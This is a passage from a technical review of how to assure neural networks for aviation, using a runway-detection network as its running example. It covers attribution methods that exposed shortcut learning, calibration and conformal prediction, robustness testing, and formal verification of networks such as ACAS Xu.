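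The team then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from a classifier's output to assign each pixel a share of it. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's map instead highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not hurt the test score.

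Two edits confirmed the suspicion. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse", even though the car was clearly visible.

The deep network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, but found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The runway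 network could develop the same fault if developers padded crops that extend past the edge of the camera image.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such findings to improve the model or the data set.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many papers reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to detect COVID-19.

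They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images generalized no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on images from their own sources and 0.70 on the others. This was surprising because the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

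The team tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not generalise better, and the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then made saliency maps by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, all taken from COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, shoulders and laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side of the body). The team checked the maps by editing the images. The table gives results for individual example images, with the network's log-odds converted to probabilities of COVID-19.

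| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Any edit to an image can change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues compared each result with 1,000 edits using random patches of the same size. None of the random patches lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker edit did. For each of the other two edits, the reported p-value of 0.005 corresponds to four random patches with a larger effect. The markers and shoulders clearly affected the scores, but none of the three edits moved a score across 50%, so these examples are less dramatic than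 the Ferrari.

The maps also gave a reason to doubt the external test. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both data sets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in both. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the remaining AUC of 0.76, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. Good results for the runway network at unfamiliar airports would be similarly ambiguous if those airports shared the misleading feature.

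The team had to recreate the published models from their descriptions, so the case did not lead to the repair of a system in use. Its main lesson was about data collection. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify possible confounders.

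Later work checks the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This check is most useful for properties of the whole image, for which saliency maps are less informative. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that selects suspect images for manual review before anyone trains a model.

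### Models trained without labels

Many developers start from a model that has learned general features from a large collection of images without task labels. A fault in that model can carry over to every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions.

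They trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's features, again using negative images from the US hospital and a mixed collection from the web. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, which largely hid a problem with the web images. The classifier wrongly labelled 40% of the 25 negative test images from the web collection as positive, but made no mistakes on the hospital's images.

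The team used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. In two example pairs of COVID-positive images, the similarity came from text written on both images. If the web collection's negative images contain similar text, this could explain the false positives. The error rate alone does not prove it, because the two sources also differ in other ways.

An experiment with ordinary photographs is a better test. BiLRP maps indicated that CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, used a text logo to match pictures of garbage trucks, while two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a logo to every truck picture, so the logo no longer helped identify the type of truck. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, compared with 0.3 for SimCLR and none for BarlowTwins, so the maps had correctly indicated which model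 would be affected.

They found a related fault in systems that look for manufacturing defects by comparing each product image with images of sound products. LRP showed that one of these systems, D2Neighbors, responded partly to very fine detail in the background. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

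In both cases the team repaired the model and repeated the test. They removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and they added a blurring step to the defect detectors. The F1 score in the table reflects both missed defects and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and measure | Original images | Changed images | Original images, after repair | Changed images, after repair |
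|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 score | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The repairs strengthen the diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause removed nearly all the loss. Kauffmann and colleagues do not report a similar repair for the X-ray model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* had already described the problem in defect detectors in 2020. It compared heat maps with the marked positions of real defects and found that every model examined relied on the wrong features at least some of the time.

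The developers of the pretrained runway network would need to check for inherited faults as well as any that arose during runway training.

### Explainability in the EASA and Daedalean projects

EASA and Daedalean ran two joint projects on neural networks in aircraft. The first used Daedalean's visual landing system as its example but did not consider explanations of individual outputs. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined such explanations using a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The project's conclusions are meant to apply to safety-critical neural networks in general.

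The second project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), argues that the main explanation of why a network can be trusted should come from its data, its development process and statistical evidence that it generalises. It gives attribution and similar methods the supporting roles of helping to check that the network uses its data in a way that suits the intended operating conditions, and giving pilots information that helps them judge an output.

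For the first role, Cima and colleagues recommend assuming that the network uses the data wrongly and collecting enough evidence to reject that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and clean saliency maps alone would not meet it. They also warn that applying these methods blindly could create "an incorrect sense of additional confidence".

Their report includes a real error in which an aircraft detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. Cima and colleagues say explanation methods could have helped show why the error happened. The resemblance is a plausible cause, but the report gives no follow-up test like those for the horse tag. Developers could test it by editing the shape of that part in helicopter images and measuring the change in the detector's confidence.

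They also point out that attribution studies usually explain detections, although failing to detect an aircraft may be more dangerous. A pilot can confirm a detection by looking at an enlarged picture of the aircraft, but a report that nothing is there is much harder to justify.

### DLR's viewer and safety net

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked on a problem where the inputs are a few numbers instead of an image. ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, needs more memory than current aircraft hardware has. Neural networks can compress it, but the networks may give wrong advice in some situations.

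*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske et al., 2024) combines two tools for finding and correcting such errors. Its Advisory Viewer plots the networks' advice as two inputs vary, and updates the plot immediately when the user changes any other input. The user can look for irregular patches in the advice. Unlike a saliency map, the plot shows the outputs themselves, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of an attribution method.

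The second tool, called a Safety Net, is a lookup table of correct outputs for the points where the networks are known to fail. The system takes its output from the table at those points. The table can be small because it contains no other points.

Christensen and colleagues describe the result as a framework for "100 % assurance of small neural networks". Such assurance depends on finding every failure, which requires a known correct answer at each point and a set of points small enough to check. The runway network meets neither condition. The number of possible colour crops of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, has more than 360,000 digits.

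### Layer diagnostics in safety files

The closest thing to a layer diagnostic in the second EASA and Daedalean project is a visual check of the first layer's filters, the small patterns of weights that the network compares with each part of an image. Cima and colleagues show 32 filters from a trained aircraft detector beside those of an untrained copy. They say noisy filters may indicate too little training, but clean-looking filters do not show that training has finished. They recommend the check only for catching problems.

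A web search found no safety or certification file that uses WeightWatcher or a similar diagnostic. It mainly returned talks and pages about the tool, such as Practical AI's *Evaluating models without test data*, a podcast interview with Martin. This is weak evidence that nobody uses the tool for safety or certification, because companies keep much of their safety documentation private. Even the public version of the EASA and Daedalean report omits its fault tree analysis and several other sections for confidentiality. Still, layer diagnostics appear to have no public case comparable to the horse tag, in which a warning led researchers to a specific fault and a second test confirmed it.

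### Unpublished cases and false alarms

Readers can't use published cases to estimate how often attribution works. Suppose developers examine 100 networks, five of which are faulty. Attribution maps lead them to suspect four of the faulty networks and 19 of the sound ones. Further tests clear the 19, and the developers publish only the four successes. Readers would see the same four reports if there had been no false alarms, and they would not hear about the fifth faulty network.

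The inventors of LRP also co-wrote the horse-tag and label-free studies, so they had a reason to look for cases that show its value. The edited images are still good evidence that those particular faults were real.

A few missed faults are published, usually because another method found them. The aeroplane padding is one example, and *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes another. Bassi and Attux found that LRP maps of chest X-rays highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but their other experiments showed that the data set was biased.

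Developers could start to fill this gap by recording every suspicious map, the edit used to test it and the result, even when the output did not change. For the runway network, they could then count how many suspicions turned out to be real faults. They would still need another way of finding faults, such as planted shortcuts or tests at new airports, to estimate how many the maps missed.

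## Statistical evidence from uncertainty estimation and robustness tests

Edited images and planted shortcuts test for faults that someone has already thought of, whereas engineers can test a network on held-out images without suspecting a particular fault. They count the network's failures on these images and infer how often it would fail on others of the same kind.

### The limit that clean trials support

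If a network fails on a fraction p of images, where a failure is a corner error of more than two pixels, the chance that n independent images produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For large n it is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Testing alone would need about three billion trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion.

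The limit holds only if the images are independent. If the 3,000 images are 100 video frames from each of 30 approaches, and a network that fails on one frame fails on the whole approach, there are only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same approach reduces the 3,000 frames to the equivalent of roughly 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275 independent ones, and the limit is then about 1.1%.

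The test images also have to come from the conditions in which the network will be used. If low sun occurs in 2% of real approaches but in none of the test images, and the network fails on 10% of those approaches, then failures in low sun alone occur in 0.2% of all approaches, which is twice the limit.

Reusing a test set can make a network seem more reliable than it is. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers test 20 versions with this failure rate on the same images, and the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. Developers who choose a version this way need new images to estimate its failure rate.

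### Calibration and sharpness

A failure rate is an average over all images, but some images are harder than others. Uncertainty estimation measures how uncertain each individual output is. A classifier usually outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The following table uses invented results for 1,000 runway detections.

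| Average stated confidence | Images | Right | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5 points |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 points |
| 99% | 400 | 392 | 98% | 1 point |

This detector is overconfident at every level. The average gap, weighted by the number of images, is an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that the ECE depends on how the confidences are grouped. They also report the Brier score, which needs no grouping. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the right answers.

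Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct miscalibrated probabilities. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. If the raw outputs for "runway" and "no runway" are 3 and 1, the probability of a runway is given as 88%. With T = 2, it falls to 73%. The order of the outputs stays the same, so the network's answers don't change.

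To be useful, an estimate must be sharp as well as calibrated. The detector in the table is right in 842 of 1,000 cases, so a detector that gave the same answers with 84.2% confidence for every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help users decide which detections to trust. For a position estimate, sharpness means a small margin of error.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output both a position and a standard deviation σ for each runway corner. Their training loss is based on the normal distribution. For one coordinate with an error of e pixels, the standard version of this loss, leaving out a constant, is

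e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

If the error is 2 pixels, a stated σ of 2 gives a loss of 1.19, an overconfident σ of 0.5 gives 7.31, and a vague σ of 10 gives 2.32. Training therefore favours σ values that match the actual errors. On runway images, the resulting values were well calibrated and often smaller than a pixel. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that a navigation filter uses the stated uncertainty to weigh the camera's position estimate against other sensors, so an overconfident network gets too much influence.

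### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Averaging their outputs usually improves accuracy, and their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. If three networks place a corner at 101, 102 and 103 pixels, the estimate deserves more trust than if they place it at 80, 102 and 131.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks, including mammography and wildlife photography. They found that ensembles of three were better calibrated than single networks, on data similar to the training data and on data from other scanners, places or populations. An ensemble of three needs the computation of three networks, which matters on board an aircraft. Agreement among the networks is also weaker evidence of a correct prediction than it seems, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake.

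### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any network into ranges with a chosen coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the right answer. It needs a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. To get 90% coverage from 999 calibration images, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Score each image by the largest of its four corner errors.
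2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, say 3.1 pixels.
3. Draw a circle with a radius of 3.1 pixels around each corner that the network predicts in a new image.

The rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images and α is the accepted error rate. Here it is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. The method assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score. In that case, all four true corners lie inside their circles. The 90% probability also holds for an inaccurate network, but its circles will be larger.

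High coverage requires many images. With 999 images, the highest possible coverage is 99.9%, and at that coverage the radius equals the largest error in the set.

The guaranteed coverage is an average over cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 approaches are clear and 100 are hazy. Circles that contain the corners in 95% of the clear approaches and 45% of the hazy ones succeed 855 + 45 = 900 times, which meets the 90% guarantee, but they fail in 55 of the 100 hazy approaches. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 999 images, the true coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

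Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around the runway. The box should contain the whole runway, because the later stages become unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible. Two standard detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on the usual measure, which requires only a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the team also required the predicted box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

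They then used conformal prediction to widen the boxes, with a target coverage of 70%. The actual coverage was 73.9% to 77.1%, and the stricter score rose to between 52.7% and 56.9%. The boxes grew by only 7 to 12 pixels per side on average. The method revealed and partly repaired a defect that was not visible in the usual score, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. A real landing system would need a much higher target and therefore wider boxes.

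### Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network receives in use and the data its developers used to train, calibrate or test it. It undermines exchangeability, which the conformal guarantee depends on. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the promised coverage held for tissue images like those in the calibration set but failed for images from a different domain. It also failed when only the class proportions changed. Engineers can adjust the method for some shifts, but *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) found that its adjustment made the sets of possible answers larger.

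Calibration can also deteriorate sharply. *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024) reports that a classifier had an ECE of 0.016 on familiar images and an average ECE of 0.201 on four other styles of picture, such as sketches and paintings. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier work had shown calibration can worsen even when accuracy is partly preserved.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on familiar images, whereas older networks tend to be overconfident. As the team corrupted the images more heavily, the newer networks' accuracy fell but their calibration improved. This is probably because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which at first offsets the underconfidence.

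This means that recalibration can worsen calibration under shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption because it removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set improved calibration under shift for single networks but often worsened it for ensembles. An assurance case should therefore report calibration separately for each condition in the operational design domain.

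Valentin, Katz and colleagues warn that a network can be highly confident and severely wrong on unfamiliar images, so they added a check on that confidence. The four runway corners supply eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation need only six numbers. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and rejects the output if the mismatch is too large for the stated margins. This check will often catch a single misplaced corner. But if all four corners move ten pixels to the left, they still look much like a runway seen from an aircraft with a slightly different heading, so the mismatch may be small.

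### Corruptions, worst cases and scenarios

Robustness tests create difficult conditions rather than relying on a sample to contain them. The simplest tests apply natural corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, at several levels of severity. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, applied ten corruptions, including dead pixels and other sensor faults, to three classifiers that score an image on a list of named concepts and then use those scores to choose a class. The ranges in the table cover the three classifiers.

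| Images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy at highest severity, average of ten corruptions | Accuracy at highest severity, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 70–75% | 27–35% | 5–9% |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 75–78% | 16–29% | 3–8% |

The average understates the damage done by noise. The figures also depend on the severity of the corruption. Zhang and colleagues set it high enough to do clear damage, so the figures do not show how often a real camera would cause such a failure. Accuracy also does not measure changes in confidence. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that under corruption a right answer may keep only weak support, while a wrong one may become overconfident.

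A second type of test searches for the worst change within a limit, such as at most ε per colour value. A common search calculates the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, trims the result to stay within the limit, and repeats. Such changes can do far more damage than noise of the same size. For example, a crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the output is roughly a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size. Random changes of +ε and −ε mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically equal to that of about 388 changes (the square root of 150,528) in the same direction. If the search picks every sign so that all the changes push the output the same way, the effect is about 388 times larger. Good results on noisy images are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

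An unsuccessful search is not much better, because it may have gone in the wrong direction. In the two-cue network from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so a search that follows the gradient never moves. But if each cue can change by up to 0.8, lowering both to 0.2 reduces the output from 1 to 0.4, which changes the answer if the threshold is 0.5. Random changes within this budget would succeed only about once in 500 tries. With 150,528 inputs instead of two, failures can be much harder to find.

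Scenario tests vary conditions that a pilot would recognize. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists ranges for six quantities in a runway-detection experiment, including distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. Testing every combination of five values per quantity takes 5⁶ = 15,625 images, and ten values per quantity take a million. Varying the weather, the time of day or the airport would require even more, and a failure could still lie between two tested values.

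The 3/n limit applies to these tests only if the engineers draw the cases at random in the proportions expected in use. A single failure proves that the network can fail but does not show how often it will. If the tests find no failures, the network may still fail on inputs they did not include, and ruling out failures throughout a set of inputs requires a proof.

### Whether attributions change before accuracy does

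Operators seldom have labels for new images, so they cannot measure accuracy as conditions change, but they can still compute attributions. In the two-cue network with both cues at full strength, integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give (0.5, 0.5). If the threshold stripes fade to half strength, the output stays at 1 but the scores become (0.33, 0.67). This change appears before any error occurs and indicates that the network now has a smaller margin before its output drops.

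Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) give the general argument for Shapley values in *Explanation Shift*. By completeness, if the output changes while the baseline (the average output) stays fixed, at least one score must change. Scores can also change when the output does not. For example, if a model adds two features with averages of 0.5 and 1.5, the inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both give an output of 2, but their scores are (0, 0) and (1, −1).

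Mougan and colleagues' detector is a second model that classifies attributions as coming from old or new data. If it does no better than guessing, they conclude that the first model is treating the new data like the old. The detector cannot predict a loss of accuracy, because the correct answers may change while the inputs, outputs and attributions stay the same. The researchers tested it on tabular data and left open whether it is useful for images.

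Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested timing most directly in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*. They gradually changed the graphs (sets of points joined by links) given to classifiers and recorded when a conformal predictor lost its promised coverage. Across four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs each, attributions gave a warning a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the loss. The classifiers' uncertainty never gave an early warning. When the useful patterns vanished suddenly, attributions gave no early warning either.

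The early warning depended on redundancy, as in the two-cue network. Szandala and Raczkowski deleted one useful pattern and measured how well each classifier performed with the other. Under one kind of change, the alarm came a median of 20.5 steps before coverage failed for the classifiers that performed well. For the others, it typically came after coverage had failed.

When irrelevant links became more common, coverage failed in all 30 runs, but the main attribution measure raised no alarm in any. A second measure, which the researchers had added only after the main measure failed a different test, detected 29 of these failures. On real Bitcoin transactions, the main measure gave 27 steps' warning of an artificial change, but none of the label-free monitors gave advance warning of the real shutdown of a darknet market.

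The image studies test whether attributions and accuracy change together, not which changes first. *AR2* (2025) reports that the displacement of heat maps under corruption correlates strongly with lost accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, severe noise substantially altered one network's Grad-CAM maps, while severe blur had less effect. A second, unrelated *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that some attribution patterns for brain recordings persisted although overall accuracy fell. Its comparison used only recordings classified correctly under noise, which probably made the maps look more stable.

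The concept scores that Zhang and colleagues studied changed even more than the answers. At the highest severity, the top concept was different in 82–91% of ImageNet images on average. This sensitivity might give operators an early warning but also raise many false alarms. In one of the three models, the total size of the concept scores hardly changed even as their order was scrambled, so monitoring that total would have missed the problem.

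### Error bars on attributions

Some attribution methods estimate the uncertainty in their scores. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) gives each feature's score a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the score with 90% probability according to the method's statistical model. If the intervals for the threshold stripes and a nearby building overlap widely, an engineer should not rank one above the other. Narrow, separate intervals suggest that more sampling would not change the ranking.

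These intervals do not account for the choice of what to measure. LIME's scores for the two-cue network were about 0.27 or almost 0.5 per cue, depending on the kernel width. With enough samples, the intervals around these two values would no longer overlap, although neither calculation contains a mistake. Narrow intervals are evidence that a score is repeatable, but they do not show that the network relies on the feature in the way a reader assumes.

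Researchers have also done the reverse, attributing the uncertainty itself to parts of the input. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) does this for conformal intervals. For the runway network, this might show that haze over one corner caused a wide margin. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller (2026) proposes a test in which researchers increase a model's uncertainty and check whether the attributions change in response. Schiller compared eight measures of the quality of such attributions and concluded that no single one was enough.

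### Weight metrics as predictors of robustness

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tested whether statistics of a network's weights can predict how well it copes with shifted data. Such predictions would let developers compare models before they had any images from a new airport. They measured how much accuracy each of 116 pretrained models for images, text, proteins and other data lost under one shift. Over all the models together, the best single weight statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with this loss.

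They then divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method. The table shows the average strength of the correlation within groups, ignoring its direction.

| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| WeightWatcher's α | 0.448 |
| Number of weights | 0.686 |
| Average stable rank | 0.724 |
| A statistic chosen separately for each group | 0.824 |

Counting the weights worked better than α. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups contain only five to 16 models and Bae and colleagues chose among at least seven statistics after seeing how well each did. If seven independent statistics had no connection to robustness, at least one would still show a rank correlation of 0.8 or stronger, in either direction, in about 63% of groups of five models. Real weight statistics overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but it is still substantial. The team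 also tested three further model families, recording the expected direction beforehand, and found it each time, which is some better evidence.

The relationship also differs in direction, since a higher value of the chosen statistic went with a larger loss of accuracy in vision transformers and a smaller loss in convolutional networks, although the statistic was different for each. A developer could not apply a rule from one type of network to the other.

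There is less evidence on calibration. *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* reports both calibration errors and weight spectra, but regularisation (measures against overfitting) affected α differently in a vision transformer and a convolutional network. These results therefore do not support using the same limit on α to check calibration in both.

### A well-calibrated detector that relies on a building

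Suppose a runway detector has learned to respond to a type of building that usually stands beside the runway. Of 1,000 calibration images with such a building, 990 also show a runway. The detector predicts "runway" with 99% confidence for all 1,000, so it is perfectly calibrated on these images. At a new group of airports, the same type of building stands beside taxiways as often as beside runways. The detector's confidence is still 99%, but it is right only half the time.

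Calibration compares confidence with the rate of right answers, without considering the reasons for those answers. The other estimates do not consider them either. Conformal margins for the corners could be small because the building also helps to predict where the corners are. An ensemble trained on the same images might agree because all its members rely on the building. Blurring the images or adding noise might not expose this reliance, since the building may remain visible.

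Attribution can suggest testing the building's influence, and statistics can then limit how often removing it is likely to affect the predictions. Suppose engineers edit the building out of 300 images, each from a different and independently chosen approach, and no predicted corner moves by more than two pixels. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that removing the building would cause a larger movement in no more than 1% of such images. This limit applies to buildings and approaches like those in the sample, and a different kind of landmark would need its own test.

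## Formal verification and explanations with proofs

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. The property combines a set of inputs with a condition on the output. For the runway network, engineers could take a test image x and consider every image x′ that differs from it by at most ε in each colour value. If c(x) is one coordinate of a predicted corner, the property could be

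if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then |c(x′) − c(x)| ≤ 2.

A verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

### Bounds, case splits and exact solvers

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. If W⁺ contains the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, the bounds before the ReLU, as *Verified SHAP* writes them, are

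z_max = W⁺x_max + W⁻x_min + b,

z_min = W⁺x_min + W⁻x_max + b.

Applying ReLU to both bounds gives the range for the next layer.

These bounds are always valid but can be loose. Consider the small network

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a safety rule requires g to be at most 1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and the interval method concludes only that g is at most 2. The rule is true, because g is simply the distance between x₁ and x₂. The interval method cannot prove it because it treats the two differences as if they could both be 1 at once.

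Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and g = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU outputs 0 and g = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole square, so the rule holds everywhere in it. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 1, so the rule would be false with any limit smaller than 1.

Another remedy is to keep a formula in the inputs instead of a range. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

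g ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and this linear bound proves the rule without any splitting. In larger networks, linear bounds leave gaps too, so most leading tools combine them with case splits. This combination is known as branch and bound. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the usual loop:

1. Search quickly for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
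2. Compute a bound on the output. If it satisfies the condition, this case is finished.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and split the case in two.
4. Repeat until no cases remain or time runs out.

An exact solver hands the whole problem to general-purpose optimisation software. Each ReLU with an input z between l < 0 and u > 0 gets a yes-or-no variable a, and its output y has to satisfy

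y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if a = 0, they force y to be 0. The maximum of g under such constraints is exactly 1. For their smallest networks, which had 20 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues found it worthwhile to call an exact solver before any splitting.

The number of cases can grow exponentially for any complete method, because each undecided ReLU may double it. With 300 undecided ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or more than 10⁹⁰. Verification is NP-hard, so no method is likely to avoid this growth in general, but good bounds often let a verifier settle most cases early.

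Bounds can also succeed where a search for harmful changes gets stuck. In the two-cue network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), a search that follows the gradient never leaves (1, 1). If each cue can fall by up to 0.7, the ReLU's input is at most 0.4, so the output is at least 0.6. This proves that no change within the limit takes the output below a threshold of 0.5.

### From collision avoidance to a yearly competition

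An early test of these methods was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Five inputs describe the two aircraft, and the lowest of the five outputs determines the advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write useful properties to verify. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

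When researchers first checked ten such properties in 2017, some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 of them and failed in 47.

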